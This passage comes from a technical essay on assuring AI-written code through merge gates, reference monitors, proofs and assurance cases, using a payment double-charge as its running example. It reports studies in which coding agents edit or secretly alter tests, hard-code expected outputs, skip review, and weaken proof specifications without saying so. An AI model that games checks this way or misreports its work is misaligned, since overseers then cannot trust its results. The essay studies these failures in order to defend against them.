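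Other projects also show little recorded human attention. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61.38% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source repositories had no recorded review, and agents wrote 71.58% of the review comments. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged open-source pull requests on which people and AI worked together had no review or comment from anyone other than the contributor. Developers who owned little of the code had these changes accepted faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A security team would want the reverse, because a newcomer's account is an obvious one for an attacker to use. However, maintainers may read changes without commenting, so actual human attention is probably higher than these records suggest.

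It is less clear that AI authorship is the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of change, so reviewers may be paying less attention to all changes.

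*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied merged faster than human ones but received more comments on average. More comments do not necessarily mean more human attention, because agents may have written many of them, as they did in the popular repositories. A company that counts comments to check whether its approvers are paying attention should therefore exclude those from agents.

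A company with more changes than its reviewers can check has to decide where it most needs a second person. If every change needs human approval, reviewers may sign more without reading more. It would be better to reserve the two-person rule for changes that could cause serious harm, such as those affecting payments, login and the approval rules themselves, and to give approvers enough time to review them. For the payment change, the approver could write down which attempts belong to one payment before she opens the agent's explanation, so that she has her own answer to compare with the code.

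If an approver closely examines one change in four and recognises every harmful change she examines, a dishonest employee has a 75% chance of getting a single harmful change through, but the 25% chance of losing their job may deter them. An attacker who controls an agent has no job to lose. If the attacker can submit three separate harmful changes, at least one will get through about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). When a rejected change looks deliberately harmful, the company should therefore suspend the agent's credentials and investigate, instead of sending the code back for another attempt.

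## Reference monitors: a check that cannot be skipped or altered

A two-person rule gives no protection if a change can reach customers by another route, or if its author can switch the rule off. Security engineers faced the same problem on shared computers in the early 1970s. They proposed the *reference monitor*, a check that always runs, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough to verify.

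### The 1972 report

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports a panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel worried most about a user with a legitimate account who writes a program to take control of the machine. Manufacturers had designed their protections to contain accidents, so the protections offered little defence against deliberate attack.

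In the panel's design, a program cannot open a file, start another program or use a device without permission from the reference monitor. The monitor compares each attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. If the list allows a clerk to read the payroll file but not to change it, the monitor blocks any program that tries to change the file on the clerk's behalf.

The monitor must meet three requirements. It must always be invoked, because one unchecked route is enough for an attacker. It must be tamperproof, because a user who can alter the monitor can alter its answers. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it always works correctly. Anderson counts any program exempt from the check as part of the "security apparatus", so it too must be tamperproof and small enough to analyse.

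Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without this limit, including when it did work for a user. The panel considered treating the whole operating system as the monitor, but the system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse. Testers had also broken into GCOS III several times. The panel did not think such tests could ever show that a system was secure, because testers who fail to break in may have missed a flaw.

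Security engineers now use the term *trusted computing base* for everything whose failure could defeat the security policy. It includes the monitor, any programs exempt from its checks, and the tools used to build them. Anderson wanted compilers to have no hidden entrances, or else their output to be checked independently. Anything outside the trusted base can be faulty or even hostile without breaking the policy, so a smaller base leaves less to verify.

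### The three requirements at a merge gate

At a merge gate, the request is a proposed change and the protected object is the shared code. The policy might be that no change to payment code merges until certain tests pass and an authorised approver has accepted that exact version.

The gate is always invoked only if it covers every route a change can take to customers. These routes include direct edits to the protected branch, releases built from another branch, and settings engineers change on live servers, such as the length of a login session. Cloudflare's "break glass" comment is a deliberate exemption, so by Anderson's rule everyone who can use it belongs to the trusted base.

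How much such a bypass matters depends on the threat. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of faulty changes and 0.6% of all changes skip review, which was Cloudflare's rate. If the skipped changes are faulty as often as the rest, about 10.5% of faulty changes get through (0.006 + 0.994 × 0.1), and closing the bypass would lower this only to 10%. But a dishonest insider will use the bypass every time, and an agent that has learned to finish tasks by whatever route works may do the same.

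To make the gate tamperproof, the company must stop the builder agent from changing what the gate runs. Teams often keep tests and pipeline configuration in the same repository as the code, so one pull request can alter all of them. The gate should therefore load its configuration from the protected branch instead of the pull request, and run on a machine the builder cannot reach.

The third requirement is harder to meet than it first appears, because the trusted base is much larger than the program that makes the decision. That program might need only a few hundred lines to check whether the tests passed and the right people approved. But it can decide correctly only if the information it receives is correct, so the systems that supply that information must be trusted too.

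| Part of the trusted base | How it could defeat the policy | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and expected outputs | A changed expectation lets faulty code pass | Use the protected copy, and require the owner's approval for edits |
| Test runner | It reports success for a test that failed or never ran | Run it outside the builder's machine, and regularly give it code with known faults |
| Pipeline configuration | It skips a check or makes it optional | Load it from the protected branch |
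| Reviewer's instructions | They exclude login sessions from the review | Keep them under the control of someone outside the release team |
| Credentials | The builder approves its own change under another name | Give the builder none that can approve or merge |
| Reviewer's model | It approves a faulty change | No complete check exists, so limit what its approval can do |

Tests depend on more than the files that contain them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which classifies ways coding agents game their tests, also lists the prepared data that tests use, stored copies of correct output, and markers that tell the runner to skip a test. An agent can alter any of these without touching the test itself.

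The test environment also affects results. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, compared standard and stricter set-ups for running coding benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.16% to 82.03% under the stricter set-up, and Cursor says the standard scores reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. A test runner can also give wrong results by accident. The defect in Sion and April's runner blocked correct programs, but a different defect could let faulty ones through.

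### When the builder controls the tests or the review

Suppose a payments engineer adds a test in which a customer pays for order 17, logs in again and retries. The test passes only if the customer is charged once. The builder's code uses the session ID in the retry key, so it charges the customer twice and the test fails.

If the builder can edit the test, it may change the expected number of charges to two and explain that a new session starts a new payment. The gate then runs the test and reports a pass. The gate was invoked, but it was not tamperproof. The builder need not be dishonest to do this, because it assumes that a retry happens within one session and may therefore conclude that the test is wrong.

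Now suppose the builder cannot edit the tests but can decide whether review runs. It adds a new login that the tests do not cover and labels the change low-risk, so the pipeline skips the reviewer. The review is not always invoked, even though the reviewer and its instructions are intact. If the builder skips the review by editing the pipeline configuration, the gate is not tamperproof either.

A company cannot forbid all edits to tests, because tests have to change when requirements do. When a change edits a protected test, the gate could instead run both the old and new versions and show the differences to the test's owner. She would see that the new version accepts two charges for one order, which is easier to notice than a session ID in the code.

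### Impossible tasks

Coding agents do alter tests, and *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often. It took 103 single-function tasks from one established benchmark and 349 tasks based on real software projects from another. It then changed the tests to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification. Each task had two versions, one with a single wrong expectation and one with tests that contradicted each other.

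The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to edit them and to stop if the tests were wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the project-task versions with a wrong expectation and 54% of those with contradictory tests, compared with 2.9% of the single-function tasks with a wrong expectation. Claude models that passed contradictory project tests mostly did so by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that treated the tested cases differently from all others.

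These rates show what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly, which can happen in practice when a test is out of date. The rates do not apply to ordinary work, where most tests agree with the specification.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced passes on impossible tasks almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them. This worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but agents could still write code to fit a wrong test.

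An agent that can report a bad test has less reason to work around it. Letting agents hand contradictory project tasks to a person cut the rate at which GPT-5 worked around the tests from 54% to 9%, although it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

Later models still game impossible tests, at rates that vary widely. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the single-function tasks with three Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, in every case by writing code to fit the wrong test. Anthropic has also run its own impossible coding tasks, and two secondary sources report its figures: *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of the company's system cards, and an article by All Things How. The table compares rates with and without an instruction against gaming the tests, except for the models in *ImpossibleBench*, where it compares looser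 and stricter instructions.

| Model and tasks | Without the instruction | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single functions, contradictory tests | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5, projects, contradictory tests | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1, projects, contradictory tests | 55% | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
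| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's tasks | 45% | 12.5% | All Things How |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, single functions, one wrong expectation | 37% | 2% | Ghosh |

The tasks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models, but it shows that an instruction can work very well on small tasks and hardly at all on larger ones. An instruction is worth adding because it takes almost no effort to add, but it relies on the builder's cooperation, which a reference monitor is supposed to make unnecessary.

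None of these results covers the newest flagship models listed in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Other recent models have shown related behaviour on solvable tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models hard problems in a sealed environment, and nearly all of them searched for an existing answer at some point.

Ghosh logged each agent's actions where the agent could not edit the log. In three runs, Sonnet 5.5 changed a test so that it would pass, ran it and then restored the original, leaving no sign of the change in the final files. A gate that relies on the builder's report of passing tests could accept this false pass, but one that reruns the protected tests itself would not.

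A model that edits a test is not always trying to deceive. In a pilot with a much smaller model, Ghosh did not at first forbid edits, and the model changed a contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and said so each time. The Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, never mentioned their workarounds while working, but they disclosed every one when the experimenter asked for a final report. A gate could require such a report, though a builder that learns to expect consequences may become less candid.

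### Passing the visible tests

An agent can pass the tests without altering them and still not build what the user asked for. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features in realistic ways without adding requirements. The study measured the gap between the pass rates on the two sets.

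The agents, which included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler and instead stored the expected results for the visible test programs. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run chose the fake because it selected versions by their scores on the visible tests. A merge gate that accepts whichever version passes the most visible tests has the same weakness.

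Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but they found few deliberate exploits. More often, features worked alone but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features did not share the information they needed. That looks more like incomplete work than cheating. The payment error is of the same kind, because retrying and logging in again each work alone, but a customer who does both pays twice.

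Showing agents more of the combined tests reduced the gap for a database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points for the compiler. A company should therefore keep some combined tests for the gate alone. It also has to replace them from time to time, because the builder learns something about their contents from each rejection.

### A large model at the gate

A gate can record that a reviewer agent ran, which version of the code it read and what instructions it had, but it cannot establish that the verdict was right. If the merge depends on that verdict, the model is part of the trusted base and has to meet the third requirement.

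No large language model can do so at present. Anderson's panel thought a few hundred thousand instructions were too many to analyse, even though people had written them for known purposes. A large model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Testing cannot replace that analysis, because the panel wanted tests whose completeness people could assure, and tests with seeded faults only estimate the average miss rate.

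The second requirement, that the check cannot be altered, is also hard for a reviewer agent to meet. When a reference monitor looks up a request in its list, nothing in the request can change the list. A reviewer agent reads the proposed code as text, and a comment in that text may influence its verdict. The builder can therefore affect the check even if the company has locked every file and credential.

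Defenders of AI review can reasonably reply that the panel never expected the whole system to be small. It wanted to collect the security functions in a small "security kernel" and leave everything else outside. A company can do the same by writing a small deterministic gate, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and using the model only for advice. The gate checks that the protected tests passed, that the reviewer ran on the current version, and that the required people approved.

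The reply works if the model can raise objections but its approval cannot replace another check. A poor model then leaves the company as protected as before, as long as human approvers do not become less careful when the model finds nothing. If the model's approval replaces a person's, the model is part of the trusted base, however small the gate is. A policy that lets an agent approve low-risk changes on its own therefore relies on the model to judge those changes and on whatever classified them as low-risk.

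### What a small gate leaves unprotected

A gate that enforces the process perfectly can still let the double charge through. This can happen when the builder doesn't change the tests, the reviewer runs on the correct version but misses the session ID, and the payments engineer approves the change without considering a new login.

Replacing the model with fixed rules would not solve this. Ghosh tested both on 55 runs in which agents had passed impossible tasks. Fixed rules applied to the protected record caught 27, while a model judging the runs caught all 55. The rules could detect an edited file but often missed code written to fit a wrong test. The rules had an advantage in a later pilot, where the protected record showed an attempted network connection that the judge had missed. Ghosh concludes that the judge should read the protected record and that neither should replace the other.

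The judge got its perfect score on short, single-function tasks, and it belonged to the same family as the models it was judging. On the project tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, two older Claude models caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating. In one case the agent's behaviour contradicted the task, but the judge accepted the agent's explanation that it was preserving compatibility with older code. A small proof checker may be a better choice than a model for properties that a company can state exactly.

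The policy can also be incomplete, for instance if it protects the payment folder but not the setting for session length.

Finally, the small gate runs on a code-hosting platform, an operating system and hardware that the company did not build and cannot fully analyse. A flaw in any of these could let someone merge code without passing the gate. The company can limit the damage by giving its security team a separate program, with separate credentials, that regularly compares the software running in production with the list of approved versions. That program would detect an unapproved payment change only after it had gone live, so the company might still have to refund some customers.

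## Simple checkers for complex producers

A small merge gate cannot determine whether payment code is correct, but it may be able to check evidence that the code is correct. If a simple program can check that evidence, the company does not have to trust whoever produced the code.

Suppose a customer transfers €8,412.37 without saying which of 20 open invoices the money is for. Finding invoices that add up to this amount could mean trying about a million combinations. Checking a proposed list only requires adding up its invoices and comparing the total with the payment. This check is equally reliable whether an accountant, a language model or a fraudster proposed the list. But it can't confirm that the customer meant to pay those invoices, because another combination may add up to the same amount.

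If a reviewer agent reads the list and reports that it looks right, the company has only a second opinion. The reviewer is about as complex as the program that made the list, so the company has to trust it too, and both may make the same mistake.

### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for an operating system to safely run programs from untrusted sources. Under this method, called *proof-carrying code*, the supplier sends a formal proof with the program. A formal proof consists of steps so small that a computer can check each one against fixed rules.

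In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the recipient of a program first publishes a safety policy, which lists what the program may do and under what conditions. Three stages follow. In certification, the supplier compiles the program and proves that it obeys the policy. In validation, the recipient works out from the code which statement needs a proof and checks that the attached proof establishes it, so the supplier cannot substitute an easier statement. In execution, the recipient can run the program as often as it likes without further safety checks.

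If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will usually no longer match it. If the altered program and proof still pass, the new program is safe too, so the recipient does not need to know who sent it. The recipient has to trust only its proof checker and its own policy, which belong to the trusted computing base. Because a proof checker has one fixed function, it should be much easier to qualify as a tool than a reviewer agent would be.

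The proof guarantees only what the policy requires. Necula's main example is a short routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only valid memory and return an integer, so a routine that always returned zero would pass too. The proof also does not show that the routine finishes.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often cannot prove in advance that a complex flight controller, such as a neural network, is safe. With *run-time assurance*, they check its behaviour during the flight instead. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller normally flies the aircraft, a simple safety controller is the backup, and a decision module switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller has one predefined manoeuvre: it rolls the aircraft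 and pulls it up.

The decision module has to switch to the safety controller before the danger becomes unavoidable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "admissible" if it meets all the safety limits, and "recoverable" if the safety controller can keep the system safe from then on. An aircraft diving 50 metres above the ground has not crashed yet, but it may already be too low for the safety controller to pull up.

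Suppose the aircraft loses 100 metres of height a second and the manoeuvre needs 300 metres. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the aircraft can lose 10 metres between checks. The module should switch when the height drops below 310 metres. If it waited at 305, the aircraft would be at 295 by the next check, too low to recover.

The complex controller can then contain any error without causing a crash into the ground, provided that the other parts work. The engineers must have worked out the recoverable states correctly, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies as the main constraint on safe switching. The sensors must also be right, because a monitor that relied on one faulty sensor, as the 737 MAX's flight-control software did, could switch at the wrong moment. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*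 (2017) adds that the original design offers no protection if an operating system crash stops the safety controller or decision module. Simplex also does not ensure that the aircraft does anything useful. If the complex controller triggers the manoeuvre every minute, the aircraft stays safe but never completes a flight.

A company could protect payments in a similar way by putting a small program between the payment code and the bank. The program would record which orders it had charged and hold any second charge until a person had reviewed it. It would stop the double charge after a new login without using any information about sessions or retry keys. It would also hold some legitimate charges, such as when an order ships in two parts. The program must act before a charge reaches the bank, because switching back to the old payment code afterwards would not refund the customer.

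### Reproducible builds

A build system turns the source code that reviewers read into the program file that customers run. An attacker who controls the build system could add the double charge to that file without changing the source. A build is *reproducible* if the same source, tools and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit.

To use this as a check, the company records the source, the build instructions and the exact versions of the compiler and libraries. Two or more parties then each build the program on their own machines. Each calculates a hash of the resulting file, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does, and they compare the hashes. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a time stamp in the file, so engineers must first remove these differences.

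If the hashes match, an attacker could have changed the file only by tampering with every party's build in the same way. For example, if they all use the same tampered compiler, it could add the same hidden code to every file. A match is also no evidence that the source is correct, because a bug such as including the session ID in the retry key will build identically every time.

This comparison works only after the source code is settled. Two runs of a builder agent on the same request will usually produce different code, and both versions may be correct, so comparing them bit by bit would be pointless.

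### Software independence in elections

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, considered voting machines whose software is too complex for anyone to be sure it is correct. They call a voting system *software-independent* if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in an election's outcome.

A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this requirement. If it records the wrong candidate, officials have no other record to compare it with. Testing such machines does not remove the problem. Rivest and Wack describe one system that could hold only 3,000 votes instead of the expected 10,000. It lost 4,400 votes and forced a partial rerun of the election, and they thought election-day tests would probably have missed the fault. A system in which voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them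 is software-independent, because officials can recount the paper by hand. It is *strongly* software-independent if they can also correct the result without holding the election again.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He also suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all the software. If the adversary could then change the outcome without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. The adversary also represents ordinary bugs that testing missed. Rivest does not count the software itself as evidence of an error, because it is too hard to evaluate.

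### Software independence in a review pipeline

A review pipeline would have to ensure that an undetected error in its models cannot cause an undetectable fault in the software that customers use. Suppose a company uses models to write, test, review and approve its payment code, and an adversary secretly replaces all of them. The double charge can then get through, and the pipeline's records will look normal because every judgement in them comes from a replaced model. The session ID is visible in the code, but under Rivest's rule that does not make the fault detectable.

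A pipeline made up entirely of models therefore fails when its own records are the only evidence available. Using models from two providers would not change this. Rivest and Wack rejected a similar proposal to let voters verify their choices on two electronic systems from different vendors, because both verifications would still depend on software.

For double charges, the company can meet the requirement by comparing its orders with the bank's records, which serve the same purpose as the paper ballots. A short script could make the comparison, even if models did all the building and reviewing. If one order in 1,000 had a double charge, a random check of 3,000 orders would find at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The company could then refund the customers, so the pipeline would be strongly software-independent for this fault.

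Even if a pipeline consists entirely of models, customers can detect double charges by reading their bank statements. Rivest likewise accepts imperfect detection in voting, as long as enough voters are alert. But the customers are then the check, and they are more likely to notice an extra €80 than a rounding error of one cent. A fault that leaks card numbers may leave no outside record at all, and the company could not recall the numbers if it found out. A company therefore has to ask, for each serious kind of fault, which record outside the models would reveal it.

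Where no such record exists, the software itself has to be correct. Rivest and Wack wanted makers of software-dependent voting systems to submit a formal proof of correctness, which was extremely expensive to produce at the time.

### Agents that write proofs

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 22 person-years. Their agent, AutoRocq, tries to automate the slowest part of such work. An existing tool turns a C program and its specification into *lemmas*, smaller statements that together establish that the program is correct. To prove each lemma, AutoRocq searches for useful facts and proposes proof steps. Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, applies each step and returns an error or whatever remains to be proved. When nothing remains, a small trusted part of Rocq checks the whole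 proof.

In one example, AutoRocq proved a lemma in under three minutes, although 48 of the 59 steps it tried failed. An expert needed 20 minutes for the same lemma. The failed steps did no harm because Rocq rejected them, but a reviewer agent that was wrong that often would be useless.

AutoRocq, running on GPT-4.1, proved 30.9% of 641 lemmas from 131 C programs, at an average of $1.22 per lemma. The programs averaged 43 lines and did not run several tasks at once. Each program produced about five lemmas, and one unproved lemma leaves a program unverified, so the share of fully verified programs could be much lower. Some of the lemmas may also be false, because some of the conditions they depend on are a language model's guesses.

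Newer models have done much better on other material. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave whole lemmas to Claude Code and let it retry up to 30 times. It proved every lemma in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026), Claude Code proved that one step of a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. A similar proof had taken human experts several months.

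| Work | Model | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 641 lemmas from small C programs | 30.9% proved |
| Tu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 60 lemmas about Linux kernel functions, such as copying text | 20% proved, or 30% with an additional automatic prover |
| Kan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris | All proved |
| Kan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries | All proved |
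| Paraskevopoulou | Claude Opus 4.6 | One compiler step, about 7,800 lines of proof | Completed in about 96 hours with human guidance, for programs that finish |

For comparison, Kan and colleagues report that Rango, a leading system from 2025, proved 32.0% of 10,396 theorems from open-source projects. Paraskevopoulou cites another 2025 study, in which language models proved 38% of a sample of theorems about a verified file system.

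The perfect scores do not mean that agents can verify any program. Experts had already stated and proved the Iris lemmas, so Claude Code could rely on a proof existing. Iris has been public since 2015, and the human proofs may have been in the model's training data. That does not make the model's own proofs less valid, but it makes the success rate a poor predictor of results on a company's new payment code. *RAIN* (2026) is somewhat reassuring because its proof agent remained effective on a recent project. Paraskevopoulou gave the model a closely related proof as a template and did not measure how much of her own time the work took.

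### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Suppose the builder agent must now prove that its payment code is correct, and writes the specification itself. It requires the server to charge at most once for each order in each session. The code does this, so the proof succeeds and the checker correctly accepts the proof. The table applies the builder's rule and the company's intended rule to order 17.

| What happens | At most one charge per order and session | At most one charge per order and user |
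|---|---|---|
| One charge in session A | Allowed | Allowed |
| Two charges in session A | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One charge in session A, another in session B | **Allowed** | Forbidden |
| The customer pays, but the server never charges | Allowed | Allowed |

The proof may make matters worse. It covers every order and session, including untested ones, so a manager could reasonably consider it stronger evidence than a set of passing tests, although both rest on the same misunderstanding.

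The builder could not prove that its session-based code satisfies the second rule, because the code violates that rule when there are two sessions, a case the builder's tests never covered. But the last row shows that this rule is incomplete too. A server that never charges anyone would satisfy it, so the company also needs a rule that a successful payment produces a charge.

### Who checks the specification

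An agent can also replace a good specification with a weaker one. In Paraskevopoulou's project, the model had to prove that a program that runs forever still does so after translation. The method counted steps and failed because the translated program could take fewer. The model removed the step count from the statement and proved what was left, without reporting the difficulty. Rocq accepted the proof, and Paraskevopoulou discovered the change only when she reached the final theorem.

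Kan and colleagues' system guards against such changes by rejecting any attempt in which the agent drops or alters a lemma, assumes the answer as an axiom, or uses the command that makes Coq accept a statement without proof. A merge gate needs similar checks, and should load the specification from a place the builder cannot edit, as it does with protected tests. These measures keep the specification unchanged, but someone still has to decide whether it is right.

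That person has to read the final statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind it. A proof about retries might assume, for example, that the database never loses a stored key. She can skip the intermediate steps, because an agent that invents a false lemma will be unable to prove it and will only waste time. The parts she has to read are usually much shorter than the proof, though they may be in a notation that few payments managers can read.

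A company can avoid this problem by showing the head of payments cases instead of formulas. A program can apply the specification to a sequence of events and report whether the specification allows it, as in the table. She would probably object to the third row at once. Engineers can also check whether the specification rejects programs they know to be wrong, such as one that never charges.

The builder may not think of a second login, so the company should add cases from past incidents and from people who handle customer complaints. The head of payments should make the final decision carefully, because a proof checker cannot correct mistakes in her specification.

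### What is hard to specify

Some qualities of code are hard to specify formally. A company can set a limit on the length of a function, but it can't formally define whether the next programmer will understand it. Kan and colleagues' system automatically enforces Iris's coding conventions, but code that follows them all can still be confusing. Security can be partly formalized. A proof can show that a program never reads another user's records, but not that it resists attacks nobody has described. A speed requirement is easy to state in milliseconds, but whether a program meets it depends on hardware and traffic that the proof may leave out.

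Rivest found a similar limit in elections. A voting machine could display one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others, and software independence would not cover this, because there is no correct outcome until the voter has chosen. A payment page can likewise make an expensive delivery option more prominent than the cheap one. The server then charges the customer once for the option she selected, and every proof and bank record matches that charge. People have to judge whether the page is fair, perhaps with a reviewer agent to point out the design.

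## Assurance cases and independent assessors

By the time a change to payment code is ready, a company may have test results, a reviewer agent's verdict, a proof and a comparison with the bank's records. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence justifies releasing the code. An *assurance case* sets out the reasoning for that decision as a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. If the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case.

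The *claim* states a property of the system. The *evidence* is whatever people can inspect to judge the claim, such as test results. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by dividing it into smaller claims. *Assumptions* are statements the argument relies on without proof. A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail, for example that the tests ran on an older version of the code.

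### A case for the retried payment

Suppose the company claims that a retried payment never charges the customer twice. The argument below divides this into four smaller claims, and all four must be true.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company has decided which attempts belong to one payment | A written decision by the head of payments | She knows how customers retry | Nobody asked her about paying from two phones |
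| 2. The code gives all those attempts the same retry key | The builder agent's tests pass | The tests include every kind of attempt | **The code and the tests come from one misreading** |
| 3. The server charges at most once for each key | Tests that send one key many times | The test servers behave like the live ones | Two servers look up a new key at the same moment, and both charge |
| 4. The server keeps each key until the last possible retry | Records of how late retries arrive | The app stops retrying within 24 hours | A new version of the app retries for three days |

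The argument fails at step 2 if the builder agent again ties the key to the login session. The agent's tests pass, but they show only that attempts within one session share a key. The customer can still pay twice, even if the other three steps are sound.

To repair step 2, the company needs evidence that does not depend on the builder's understanding, such as tests by someone who has not seen the code. The company should keep the defeater in the case and note how it responded, so that a later reader can disagree.

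### Assessors and reviewers

Unlike a reviewer, who looks for defects in the work, an *assessor* judges whether the evidence supports the claim. An assessor might never open the file where a reviewer might notice the session ID in the retry key, but might ask who wrote the tests and whether any of them includes a second login.

A reviewer and an assessor can reasonably disagree about the same change. In Sion and April's experiment, the builder correctly tied the retry key to the user but did not test this. A reviewer would find no defect in that code, but an assessor should still reject step 2 until someone supplies the missing test.

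Engineers often draw assurance cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses linked boxes for claims, arguments and evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the four stages of review in the GSN standard, each harder than the one before. The assessor first works out how each claim connects to its evidence, then looks for structural errors such as circular arguments, then checks that the wording is complete and unambiguous, and finally judges whether the evidence is sufficient and looks for defeaters. The payment case would probably pass the first three stages, because step 2 is clearly worded and has evidence attached, so only the fourth would expose the problem.

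In British defence, an independent adviser may audit a project's safety case, and Ministry of Defence guidance treats approval inside the project separately from approval outside it. In European railway signalling, the supplier similarly prepares a safety case, and an independent safety assessor reports on whether it is adequate. Whoever is responsible for accepting the system then decides what to do with the assessor's opinion.

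Assessors can also check the wrong thing. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An agent would repeat this mistake if it only checked that every box in a diagram had a document attached.

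### What a security certificate covers

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems, gives independent assessors a more formal role. The vendor writes a *security target*, which lists the threats the product should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and its security functions. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a national certification body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. The vendor usually pays the laboratory, so the certification body's oversight is an important protection against pressure from the vendor.

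The certificate often states an *evaluation assurance level* (EAL), from 1 to 7. A higher level means the vendor supplied more evidence and the laboratory examined the product more deeply. EAL1 relies mainly on testing what the product does, while EAL7 requires a formally verified design.

An EAL does not measure how strong the product's protections are. A product with one modest security function can have a higher EAL than a product with many. The certificate also does not guarantee that the product has no vulnerabilities, and it applies only to the version and configuration the laboratory evaluated. If the security target for a payment terminal covers only the theft of PINs, a shop could learn nothing about double charges even from an EAL7 certificate.

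A company should read the settings of a reviewer agent in the same way. A "deep" setting indicates roughly how much effort the agent made, but the company still has to ask which claim the agent examined, on which version of the code and under which assumptions.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why a safety case completed in 2005 had not prevented the accident.

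The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a separate company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

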